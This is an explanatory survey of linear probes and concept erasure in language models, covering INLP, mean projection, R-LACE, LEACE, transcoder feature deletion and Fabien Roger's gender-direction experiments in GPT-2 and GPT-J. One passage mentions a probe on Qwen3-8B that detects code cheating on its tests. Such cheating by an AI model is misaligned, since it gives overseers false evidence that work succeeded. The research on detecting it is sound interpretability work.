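The features best aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. This is the clearest sign that part of the probe's score comes from information the model does not use to answer.

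A feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score, so its alignment matters only if the feature is active. In the second row, by contrast with the first, the researchers selected features by their actual contribution, and deleting them affected the model almost as much as deleting the whole direction. The probe's score therefore comes largely from features that affect the answer, and ranking features by alignment alone is misleading. The gradient ranking has the same defect, because deleting an inactive feature has no effect, however steep the gradient.

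The random control is also weaker than it looks, because most randomly chosen features will be inactive and deleting them barely changes the activation. The gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12.2% versus 8.5% when the researchers selected features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

Deleting the features mostly pushed the model towards answering "False", so the changed answers don't show that it could no longer tell which statements were true. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but those answers still changed at nearly three times the rate of the others. The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

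Sparse autoencoders also miss part of the activation, so they can't explain a probe whose signal lies in that part. In this experiment, the rebuilt activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals. Another probe, on Qwen3-8B, detects code that cheats on its tests. The rebuilt activations preserved only 26% of its score, and deleting 50 features changed 33% of its predictions on the rebuilt activations but 2% on the originals.

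### Tracing the probe's score and the next token

Palit and colleagues compared what produces a probe's score with what produces the next token. They used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate the output of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. For each prompt, they built two graphs showing how earlier transcoder features contribute to later ones and finally to a target. The target was the probe's score in one graph and the next token's logit in the other.

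They then deleted the features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts per concept.

| Concept | Original probe score | Probe-only features deleted | Next-token-only features deleted | Shared features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0% of tokens changed) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
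| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity and sentiment, deleting the probe-only features removed most of the probe's score but did not change any next tokens. Toxicity would be easy to decode without deep analysis of the text, because two first-layer features that respond to slurs and expletives carried most of the signal.

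Some of this separation is inevitable because the next-token graph keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the logit, so the features outside it have little effect on that token. The more informative result is that so much of the probe's score came from those outside features. The probes were mean-difference directions, so the experiment does not show how much of a logistic probe's score would come from features outside the graph.

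Counting changes in the most likely next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. A model that has just processed an insult may need to represent the insult's toxicity several words later, or may become slightly less likely to repeat it, and the table would not show either effect.

Deleting the shared features also lowered the toxicity score, by 66 points, which is slightly more than deleting the probe-only features did. It changed 38% of the next tokens. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for most of the score, and deleting even the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens. This agrees with the result from Gemma-2-9B, where deleting the whole truth direction changed 18% of the answers.

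## What projecting out a direction removes

Projecting out a probe's direction always disables that probe, because every activation then has the same coordinate along that direction. But a new probe and the model's later layers can still use the rest of the activation.

### A label written twice

Jiang gives a minimal example. A network writes a label y, say 1 for "she" and −1 for "he", into two coordinates:

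h = (y, y).

Suppose the probe uses only the first coordinate. Projecting out its direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now gives every sentence the same score, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate as accurately as the old one did from the first.

The model fails if its later layers read the first copy, but its behaviour doesn't change if they read the second. Gender is still fully decodable in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs gender information.

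Jiang found both patterns in small networks. Deleting the probe direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third on a task about nested brackets, but reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% on the odd-or-even task. Yet after the deletion, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 runs across the tasks.

Projecting out the diagonal (1, 1) would have removed both copies in the example, because the activation moves along that diagonal when y changes. The projection leaves (0, 0). An unpenalized probe need not learn the diagonal, since any two weights with a positive sum classify these activations perfectly. A weight penalty favours the diagonal, because equal weights produce the same output with the smallest sum of squares. The result is this clean only because the two copies are identical.

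### Two unequal copies

The loud and quiet coordinates from earlier both carry gender, but the gap between "she" and "he" is 6 in coordinate 1 and 0.6 in coordinate 2. The probe relies almost entirely on coordinate 2 because it is less noisy. The table compares two deletions, each of which sets the deleted coordinate to its overall mean.

| | No edit | Probe direction deleted | Mean-difference direction deleted |
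|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a new linear probe | 99.9% | 84% | 50% |
| Gap for a layer that adds the coordinates | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Gap for a layer that reads only coordinate 2 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Share of total variance removed | 0% | 0.7% | 99.5% |

Deleting the probe direction leaves coordinate 1 almost intact, which is enough for a new probe to reach 84% accuracy. The effect on a later layer depends on which coordinates that layer reads, as with networks A and B earlier. For a layer that reads only coordinate 2, the gap reverses slightly, because the probe direction tilts a little towards coordinate 1. The projection therefore leaves a small, inverted copy of coordinate 1 in coordinate 2.

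Projecting out the mean-difference direction, by contrast, makes μ₁ − μ₀ zero. A later layer that reads the activation through weights r receives an average gap of r·(μ₁ − μ₀) between the two classes, so that gap becomes zero whatever the layer's weights are.

Removing coordinate 1 is a large edit because that coordinate holds nearly all the variance. The edit removes gender along with whatever else the network stores there, so if the model's behaviour then changes, the loss of gender may not be the reason.

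### Iterative nullspace projection

An obvious response to a concept that survives one deletion is to keep deleting. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project its direction out of all the activations. What remains lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
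3. Train a new classifier on the result and project out its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Each classifier's direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the steps combine into a single projection that removes all the directions. In the two-coordinate example, a new probe still reaches 84% accuracy after the first step. The second step has to remove the only remaining dimension, so INLP removes all other information along with gender.

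Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. They took the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women, measured along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly.

A single direction, "he" minus "she", had defined the labels. After the researchers deleted it and nine similar directions, from pairs such as "man" and "woman", a new classifier still predicted the labels with 80.7% accuracy. Words that lie far apart along "he" minus "she" evidently differ in other ways too. Ten steps of INLP reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 steps reduced it to 49.3%.

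They concluded that gender in these vectors spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. The next two methods showed that one was enough.

### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose mean projection, which computes the average vector of each class and projects out the difference between the averages. They repeated the GloVe experiments with it. INLP generally needed 10 to 15 projections to reduce a linear classifier to chance accuracy.

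| Classes | Method | Projections | Accuracy of a new linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, female | Mean projection | 1 | 50.6% |
| Male, female | INLP | 14 | 50.5% |
| Male, female, neutral | Mean projection | 2 | 34.2% |
| Male, female, neutral | INLP | 12 | 34.9% |

You can't infer how many directions a concept occupies from the number of steps INLP takes. Many perpendicular classifiers can each predict gender because the mean difference has a component along each of their directions. INLP removes these components one at a time, while mean projection removes their sum at once.

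A single INLP step can achieve very little. If the classifier is a support vector machine and the classes are separable, projecting out its direction guarantees only that the next classifier will make at least one mistake.

The extra INLP steps also changed the word vectors in ways unrelated to gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words. INLP changed 43 of these 120 neighbours, while mean projection changed 8.

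INLP had also appeared to improve the vectors. After 35 steps, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that the gender component had been lowering the correlation. Mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers just as well, but raised the correlation only to 0.385. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed it with 34 random projections, the correlation averaged 0.478, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions.

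### R-LACE

INLP deletes the direction that predicts the concept best. But the aim is to leave the next classifier as little as possible to work with, and a different direction may do that better. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, optimize for this aim directly. They set up a game between a predictor with weights w and a projection P that deletes a fixed number of dimensions:

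min over w, max over P, of Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·Phᵢ).

The predictor tries to make the loss small, and the projection tries to make it large.

For linear regression the game has an exact solution. If the rows of X are the activations and y holds the targets, both centred on zero, the best single direction to delete is

Xᵀy,

the covariance between the activations and the target. After this deletion, no linear regression does better than predicting the average. The first direction INLP deletes is instead that of the best regression weights,

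(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With two classes, Xᵀy points along the difference between the class means, and the regression weights point in the same direction as the unpenalized probe. The game therefore gives the same result as mean projection in this case.

Logistic classifiers have no such formula, and the search is also awkward because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. The researchers therefore relax the problem, which gives the method its name, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure). They let P be any mixture of projections, that is, any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm repeatedly takes a gradient step that improves w, then one that improves P, then moves P to the nearest allowed matrix.

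They tried both methods on short biographies. They took the final activations of the language model BERT and reduced these to 300 dimensions before editing them. After each edit, they trained new classifiers to predict the person's gender and profession.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
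| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guess the most common class | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Deleting one classifier's direction lowered the next classifier's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. R-LACE also deleted one direction, but gender accuracy fell to chance.

On GloVe, removing a single R-LACE direction also reduced gender accuracy to almost 50%, while accuracy was still above chance after INLP had removed 20 directions. INLP needed fewer directions in Haghighatkhah and colleagues' experiments, so the number probably depends on how the classifiers are trained.

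### Why equal class means are enough

*LEACE* (2023) proves a theorem that explains these results. For a concept with any number of classes, the following two statements are equivalent:

- Every class has the same mean activation.
- For every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant prediction.

A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average loss of the individual predictions. Squared error and cross-entropy, the loss used to train logistic probes, are convex.

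Equal class means are sufficient because no linear predictor b + Wh can then do better than a constant. Since the loss is convex, replacing the predictions within each class by their average does not increase it. The average for class k is b + Wμₖ, where μₖ is the class mean. If all the class means are equal, this average is the same for every class, so the new prediction is a constant.

To see why they are necessary, start with a logistic probe that always predicts π, the share of "she" sentences. This is the best constant. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is

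π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁).

The constant predictor can be optimal only if the means are equal. If they differ, the gradient is not zero, and a small step against it gives a better predictor.

Marks and Tegmark point out that, with two classes, a projection that deletes one dimension can remove all the linear information only if it deletes the mean-difference direction. Projecting out a probe's direction does this only if the probe points along that direction. For a concept with k classes, removing all the linear information requires deleting at most k − 1 directions, because the differences between k class means span at most k − 1 dimensions.

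### The smallest edit that works

The theorem requires the difference between the class means to disappear, but leaves some choice about how far to move each activation. *LEACE* illustrates this with two coordinates. The first is random noise x, either 1 or −1, and the second is x + z, where z is the label, also 1 or −1. Only the second coordinate's average differs between the classes.

Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which moves it by a mean squared distance of 2. But x can be recovered from the first coordinate, so you could set the second coordinate to x instead, which removes only z and moves it by a mean squared distance of 1. Both methods make the class means equal.

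The method that the paper introduces, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), finds the smallest such edit for any dataset. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then projects out the directions that correlate with the label, then undoes the rescaling. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − s(h)(μ₁ − μ₀), with s(h) = w·(h − μ) / w·(μ₁ − μ₀),

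where μ is the overall mean and w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) are the weights of an unpenalized probe. On a balanced dataset, s averages ½ for "she" sentences and −½ for "he" sentences.

LEACE and mean projection both move activations along the mean-difference direction. Mean projection removes each activation's full coordinate along that direction, including noise and anything else stored there. LEACE uses the probe to estimate the activation's class and subtracts roughly that class's offset. The probe's weights are therefore useful for erasure because they determine how far to move each activation, though not in which direction.

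In the example with the loud and the quiet coordinate, the mean squared distance is 18.0 for mean projection and 10.0 for LEACE. It would be 9.1 if you knew every label and subtracted the exact offsets. Mean projection reduces the within-class standard deviation of coordinate 1 from 3 to 0.03. LEACE reduces it only to 2.8, so it preserves most of the other information in that coordinate.

On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced accuracy at predicting gender to chance and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, then rose to 78.1% after the researchers refitted the profession classifier.

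### When accuracy stays above chance

The theorem covers convex losses, but accuracy is not a convex loss because it counts every mistake equally, however far the activation is from the boundary.

Suppose nine in ten "she" activations have a coordinate of 1 and the tenth has −9, while nine in ten "he" activations have −1 and the tenth has 9. Both classes have a mean of zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the activations correctly. Training a logistic probe would not produce this threshold, because the outliers would give a probe that used it a higher loss than a constant prediction. Searching directly for the most accurate threshold would easily find it.

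*Minimizing the Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) proves a more extreme version of this. For any convex loss, there are datasets where the linear classifier with the lowest loss gets almost everything wrong, even though another linear classifier gets almost everything right.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose a projection based on the Tukey median, a many-dimensional version of the median that a few outliers cannot move far. This projection guarantees a minimum number of mistakes for any linear classifier trained afterwards. But the guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, the minimum is only about 25 mistakes. The Tukey median also takes a lot of computation, so they recommend mean projection in practice.

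Equal means over a whole dataset don't imply equal means within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in the INLP paper that gender might be undetectable across all the biographies but still detectable among nurses. The difference between the men's and women's means could be positive among nurses and negative among surgeons, and cancel overall. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested for this by training linear probes separately within each class of the main task. Low leakage over the whole dataset did not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

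### What nonlinear probes can recover

Two classes can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. If every "he" activation has a coordinate of 0, and "she" activations have 1 or −1 equally often, both means are zero. A linear predictor then does no better than a constant one, but squaring the coordinate separates the classes perfectly.

Real word vectors also keep such information. A small neural network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 steps of INLP on GloVe, and with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection. After R-LACE, both a small network and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel exceeded 90%. The same type of support vector machine had done no better than chance after INLP, so the failure of one nonlinear probe is poor evidence that the information is gone.

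A transformer's feed-forward blocks are also small networks with a hidden layer, so a later block could in principle compute gender from activations in which no linear probe can detect it. But a nonlinear probe that recovers gender after the edit was trained on the edited activations, while the model's weights were fixed before the edit. The probe's success therefore does not show that the model can still use the information.

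Removing nonlinear information as well usually takes a much larger edit. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection after which the classes have the same distribution, not just the same mean. On GloVe, they lowered a nonlinear probe's accuracy to 51.8%, but only by reducing the vectors to 125 dimensions. On the BERT biographies, they kept 150 of 768 dimensions. The nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, against 53.5% for guessing, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

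*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to produce a new vector that is statistically independent of the concept, and a second to rebuild the original activation from that vector and the concept's label. The paper proves that if both networks succeed perfectly, the new vector keeps all the information in the activation except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, and training is not guaranteed to succeed perfectly.

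*LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless you know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store a concept in encrypted form, and finding it to delete it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

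## Projection experiments on gender in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Roger's 2022 experiment compared two ways of choosing one gender direction to delete. The first trains an ordinary linear classifier and uses its direction. The second, R-LACE, searches for the direction whose deletion makes it hardest for a new classifier to predict gender.

### Two directions in the middle of GPT-2

He took activations between layers 23 and 24 of the 48-layer GPT-2 for sentences about men and about women. He then projected out each direction in turn by setting every activation's coordinate along that direction to the median.

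| | No edit | Classifier's direction deleted | R-LACE's direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a new classifier | 95% | 90% | about 50% |
| Bias | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The bias measure is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she", divided by the larger of the two. It is 0 if the model has no preference and 1 if it is certain of the pronoun that fits the sentence. Deleting the classifier's direction lowered the measure by 6%. Deleting R-LACE's direction lowered it by 16%, but the model still usually preferred the right pronoun. With classifiers alone, Roger had to delete more than five directions to noticeably affect the model's use of gender.

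The two directions had a cosine of 0.6, which is an angle of 53°. Suppose that R-LACE's direction is also the mean-difference direction, which it should be close to if deleting it leaves a linear classifier at chance. Projecting out the classifier's direction then shortens the gap between the class means only to

√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

of its original length. That is plenty for a new classifier to use, and for the later layers too.

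Why the bias stayed at 0.73 after the R-LACE edit is harder to explain. A later attention head can't recover gender by attending to the word "She" in the input, because it can only read the activations that reach its own layer. If Roger edited those activations at every token, as he did in his follow-up, they must still have contained gender in some form. They may have encoded it nonlinearly, or the gender difference may point one way at the pronoun and another way at later words. In the second case, a classifier trained on all the tokens together could be at chance even though the class means still differed at each kind of token.

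Roger also printed nine completions from each version of the model, using matching random seeds. Three continued a sentence about unicorns, three a complaint about someone called Brigitta, and three the same complaint about someone called Ezra. Deleting the classifier's direction left five of the nine completions unchanged, while deleting R-LACE's direction left only one unchanged. After the R-LACE edit, one completion referred to Ezra as "she", but none referred to Brigitta as "he".

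All three unicorn completions also changed, so the R-LACE edit affected more than gender. Roger thought completions diverged from the originals more slowly when the text was not about gender, which would suggest that the edit was at least partly specific to gender. But he gave no figures for a random direction, and nine completions are too few to settle the question.

### The corrected interpretation

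Roger first published the opposite explanation, that the classifier had found the direction with the largest difference between the groups, and R-LACE had found one with a smaller but cleaner separation. Since R-LACE's direction had more effect, he concluded that networks don't seem to use the directions along which their activations vary most, and said this puzzled him.

The titles of two of his figures were originally swapped, which he noticed and corrected while running extra experiments suggested by a commenter. The classifier's direction gives the clean separation, and R-LACE's gives the large difference. This fits the theory of probe directions, because how well a classifier works depends on the gap relative to the noise, not on the gap's absolute size.

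A "large difference" here means a large distance between the "he" and "she" activations, not that the direction has the greatest total variance. In the earlier example with sentence length, the first principal component had a variance of 400 but no gender gap. R-LACE's objective would not favour deleting it, because that would not make gender any harder to predict. So Roger's corrected result does not show that the most variable directions are the most important ones.

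The direction R-LACE finds can have both a large gap between the groups and a lot of unrelated variation. Roger noted that R-LACE's direction in GPT-2 involved "very large features" as well as large changes between them. Deleting such a direction removes more than gender, which may be why the unicorns were affected.

Roger also suggested, after the correction, that the model relies on large features rather than the clean one. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the effect of a deletion is roughly the distance it moves the activation times the response of the later layers. Even if the network responded equally to both directions, deleting the one with the larger gap would affect it more. Testing whether GPT-2 makes little use of the clean direction would require comparing the effects of equally large movements along each direction.

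### Checks on other concepts and models

Roger tested one other concept, the political left and right, and found the same pattern. But the model he had edited for gender behaved strangely on the political tests, which gave him a reason for caution.

A commenter wondered whether dropout was the cause. Dropout sets random parts of the activations to zero during training, so GPT-2 might have learned to keep extra copies of important information. Roger repeated the experiment on GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller model that he believed had been trained without dropout, and found similar results, so dropout is probably not the explanation. However, the direction R-LACE found in that model had an extremely large magnitude, and deleting it damaged the model's abilities on every subject. The rescaling by layer normalization described earlier could cause this kind of damage.

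The same commenter suspected that breaking a model is easier than editing a concept in it. As a better test, the commenter suggested reversing the coordinate along the direction instead of flattening it, so that "he" activations move to the "she" side and vice versa. Roger tried this, and also tried doubling the coordinate to strengthen the concept.

| Edit | Bias, classifier's direction | Bias, R-LACE's direction |
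|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Flattened to the median | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Reversed | 0.68 | −0.29 |
| Doubled | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Reversing R-LACE's direction made the wrong pronoun more likely than the right one. In the Ezra example, all three original completions used "he", two still did after flattening, and none did after reversing. Random damage would push the bias towards zero but not reverse it, so this is the best evidence in the post that R-LACE's direction carries gender.

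The classifier's direction had some effect too. Reversing it lowered the bias by 0.19, and doubling it raised the bias slightly, as you would expect if the model uses that direction a little. Doubling R-LACE's direction lowered the bias instead. Roger guessed that the edit had broken too much else for the model to become more confident.

A reversal moves each activation twice as far as flattening does, but it changed the bias about four times as much for the classifier's direction and eight times as much for R-LACE's. Part of this difference probably comes from the measure, because a moderate shift in the pronouns' logits barely changes a ratio of probabilities when one pronoun is already far more likely than the other. The small effects of flattening may therefore understate how much the logits moved.

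### The dispute about borderline sentences

Another commenter objected that the classifier had probably measured mostly outliers and borderline cases rather than gender. Roger replied that it labelled almost every sentence correctly, so it could not have learned only about outliers. The commenter answered that if one hyperplane separates the classes almost perfectly, many others usually do too, and the borderline cases determine which one the classifier learns.

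Both are partly right. The classifier's accuracy shows that its direction carries information about typical sentences, though typical sentences may not have determined that direction. In the earlier formula for a logistic probe, each sentence contributes to the weights in proportion to the probe's error on it, so sentences the probe classifies easily contribute little.

A third commenter suggested a support vector machine, which finds the direction with the widest margin. Roger expected no change. The INLP paper had used such a classifier with very similar results, and he said that the groups always overlap slightly, so there is no true margin. Haghighatkhah and colleagues argue that a slight overlap makes little difference to the problem, because as long as the classifier makes few mistakes, most points in the interior of each class still don't influence its direction. Roger later added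 a note to his post calling their account a satisfying explanation of the whole phenomenon.

Roger also reported that an L2 penalty on the classifier's weights made no difference. This seems to conflict with the result that a strong enough penalty turns a probe towards the mean difference. He did not give the penalty strengths he tried, but they were most likely too weak to turn the probe far. His check shows that ordinary regularization doesn't solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out that a stronger penalty would.

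Shauli Ravfogel, first author of the INLP and R-LACE papers, wrote in the discussion that the effect had also surprised his team. R-LACE had begun as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, which failed for classification. In general, the direction that encodes a concept most clearly differs from the direction whose removal hides it.

For some other objectives, the best direction is also the best one to delete. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for problems that maximize v·Av for a fixed symmetric matrix A, such as principal component analysis, where A is the covariance matrix. The best v is the top eigenvector, and deleting it lowers the maximum at least as much as deleting any other single direction would. A classifier's loss does not have this form. It depends on the gap between the classes relative to the noise, and the solution changes once the first direction is removed.

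Other researchers had criticized INLP and R-LACE for relying on correlations and constructed cases in which INLP's directions differ substantially from the true ones. Ravfogel accepted that such cases exist but doubted that they explained Roger's result. He noted that INLP has to delete many directions even to hide a concept in its own training data, so poor generalization to new data can't be the main reason.

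Gender may also be unusually hard to delete. One commenter suggested that the model could still work out the pronoun from features that often accompany gender in text, such as wearing a dress or having long hair. Another proposed testing something with fewer associations, such as British versus American spelling. Roger agreed that a different concept might be clearer, but thought most would be less sharply defined than gender, and his method ideally uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the target concept.

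### Activation patching in GPT-J

In a follow-up post, Fabien Roger replaced deletion with the swap test described earlier, a form of activation patching. He ran most of the new tests on GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, 28 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, and tried five layers.

In "but his favorite color is", for example, each token got the coordinate along v that it had in "but her favorite color is". Roger then looked at a word that the model considers more likely after "her", such as "pink". If p is its probability in the patched run, and p_her and p_his are its probabilities in the two normal runs, then

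success = (log p − log p_his) / (log p_her − log p_his).

For example, if "pink" has a probability of 1 in 100 after "her" and 1 in 10,000 after "his", a patched probability of 1 in 1,000 counts as 50% success. Roger limited every score to between 0 and 1. A patch that pushes the output the wrong way therefore scores 0 instead of a negative number, so even a useless direction could average a little above zero.

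He wrote five sentence patterns for training, such as "She took" and "He took", where the model should continue with "her" or "his". He wrote 11 others for testing, some of them much harder. In one, the model had to infer the more likely pronoun from "Arden loves to dance" or "Arden loves to fight". He also tested some sentences in French.

Roger compared four directions that did not come from training on patches:

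- the linear probe's direction
- the difference between the unembedding vectors for "she" and "he"
- the gradient direction, along which a small change most favours "she" over "he"
- R-LACE's direction

The probe's direction did almost as badly as the unembedding and gradient directions. R-LACE's direction worked relatively well and was the only one of the four to transfer to the harder sentences and, to some extent, to French.

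The failure of the gradient is informative, because in a simpler network it would have succeeded. Let Δ be the difference between the "her" and "his" activations at one token, and let g be the gradient of the output f. Patching along a unit vector v moves the activation by (Δ·v)v and changes f by about

(Δ·v)(g·v).

If the later layers were linear, the whole difference in f between the two sentences would be Δ·g. Patching along v = g/‖g‖ would change f by exactly this amount, so the patch would succeed completely however little the activations differed along v. The same reasoning applies to the unembedding direction at the last layer, apart from the final normalization. Roger found that the unembedding direction worked on simple sentences at the last layer but failed in the middle of the network.

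So at least one of these assumptions must be false in the middle of GPT-J. The later layers are not linear, and the gradient differs across sentences and tokens, but Roger used one fixed direction for all of them.

Roger concluded that simple probing fails to find directions that are causally responsible for a network's output, but the probe did better in his GPT-2 experiments than in GPT-J. In GPT-2, the gradient was also almost as good as R-LACE on sentences like the training ones, though it transferred less well.

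In later work, some probe directions had clear effects on behaviour. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on activations at the last token before a model begins to write out its reasoning. On most tasks the probes predicted the model's final answer with an AUC above 0.9, meaning that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one more than 90% of the time. Steering the activations along the probe directions also affected the answers. This counts against the broader claim that probe directions have no causal role, but it is consistent with Roger's finding on deletion, since steering can move an activation much farther than deletion does.

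### Causal Direction Extraction

The success of a patch is differentiable, so Roger could also search for the best direction directly. He called this method Causal Direction Extraction. For each pair of sentences A and B, let N(A) be the model's normal output on A, and let N_v(A, B) be its output on B after patching in A's coordinate along v. Gradient descent then looks for the unit vector v that minimizes

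Σ [ KL(N(A) ‖ N_v(A, B)) + KL(N_v(A, B) ‖ N(A)) ].

Roger used the KL divergence in both directions to penalize the patched model for making likely words unlikely and for making unlikely words likely. Like distributed alignment search, the method learns a direction from the results of interventions.

On gender in GPT-J, the learned direction slightly outperformed R-LACE's. It transferred well to the harder sentences and to French, and took about 15 minutes to find, compared with a few hours for R-LACE. Its patching scores were expected because it was trained to succeed at patching, but it also had the largest effect when Roger projected it out.

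He initially noted that at layer 7, deleting R-LACE's direction did slightly more damage to unrelated concepts. He later gave this less weight in the comments, because R-LACE had produced different directions on different runs and might just have produced a worse one at that layer by chance.

Roger also tried to learn a direction from deletion, looking for one whose removal would stop GPT-2 from assigning a higher probability to "her" after phrases like "She forgot", while leaving its predictions on unrelated text intact. The directions he found this way were always worse at removing this bias in new sentences than the one he had learned from patching. He suspected that the training signal contained too little information and rewarded making a few of the right answers extremely unlikely.

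The patching method worked better on some concepts than others. The politics dataset had a third as many sentences, and the direction learned from it performed poorly and also affected the gender tests. A third dataset gave the model five true facts or five false ones and tested whether it would complete a sixth with a matching true or false answer. The method partly succeeded on this test in GPT-J and did less well in the smaller GPT-2.

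Roger took the failures as a sign that the method finds concepts the model already has rather than inventing them. This is somewhat reassuring, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) later showed that a patch can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway. A direction can therefore pass the test even if the model does not ordinarily use it.

When Roger plotted the test sentences along the successful gender direction, their positions followed no clear linear pattern, so even this direction was not a simple scale from "he" to "she". With two learned directions, the sentences formed two clusters, and a straight line could separate the genders within each. He thought this might explain why a single probe had trouble finding the right direction. The gender direction also rotated gradually from layer to layer, so a direction from one layer may not work at another.

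### Larger models and less tidy text

At a commenter's suggestion, Roger repeated the tests on models with between 19 million and 13 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. The unembedding direction worked slightly better in small models on average, and small models transferred to French about as well as large ones.

In these tests he also tested the mean-difference direction, and reported that it was "pretty close to RLACE while being extremely cheap to compute". This agrees with the theory of linear erasure, in which the difference between the class means is the one direction that must be removed. It also means that subtracting one class mean from the other gave much of R-LACE's advantage over the probe.

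Roger had written the sentence patterns for gender himself, and he said his data were too weak to prove or disprove that he had found a direction that mostly captured gender. He later tried a less artificial dataset, made by automatically swapping the pronouns and names in ordinary web text. Causal Direction Extraction worked much less well on it, but deletion based on the mean difference, including mean projection and LEACE, still worked reasonably well.

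This result and a second experiment made Roger less enthusiastic about his method. In the second experiment, he deleted the gender direction and ran gender-bias benchmarks, but the deletion did not consistently reduce the bias. His training sentences state a person's gender outright, whereas such benchmarks often test whether a model assumes, for example, that a nurse is a woman. A direction that separates "she took" from "he took" does not necessarily carry that assumption.

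## Removing every direction a probe can find

To test whether a model needs a concept, rather than just one direction, a researcher has to remove everything a linear probe could use to predict the concept.

### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used BERT, a transformer that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They ran INLP on its final activations, which have 768 dimensions, until a new classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

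Each erasure had two controls. The first deleted an equal number of random directions. The second restored the erased label as an extra vector attached to each activation and retrained the output layer. If BERT had lost only the label, its accuracy should recover.

In the main test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it started at 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions deleted |
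|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy well above chance, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure. That is weak evidence by itself, because with six properties the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The number of deleted directions also varied from 22 to 738, so the damage is hard to compare across properties.

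The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since one decodable but unused property is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can decode. But the edit came just before the output layer, so BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, erasing them from layers 5 to 7 did the most damage.

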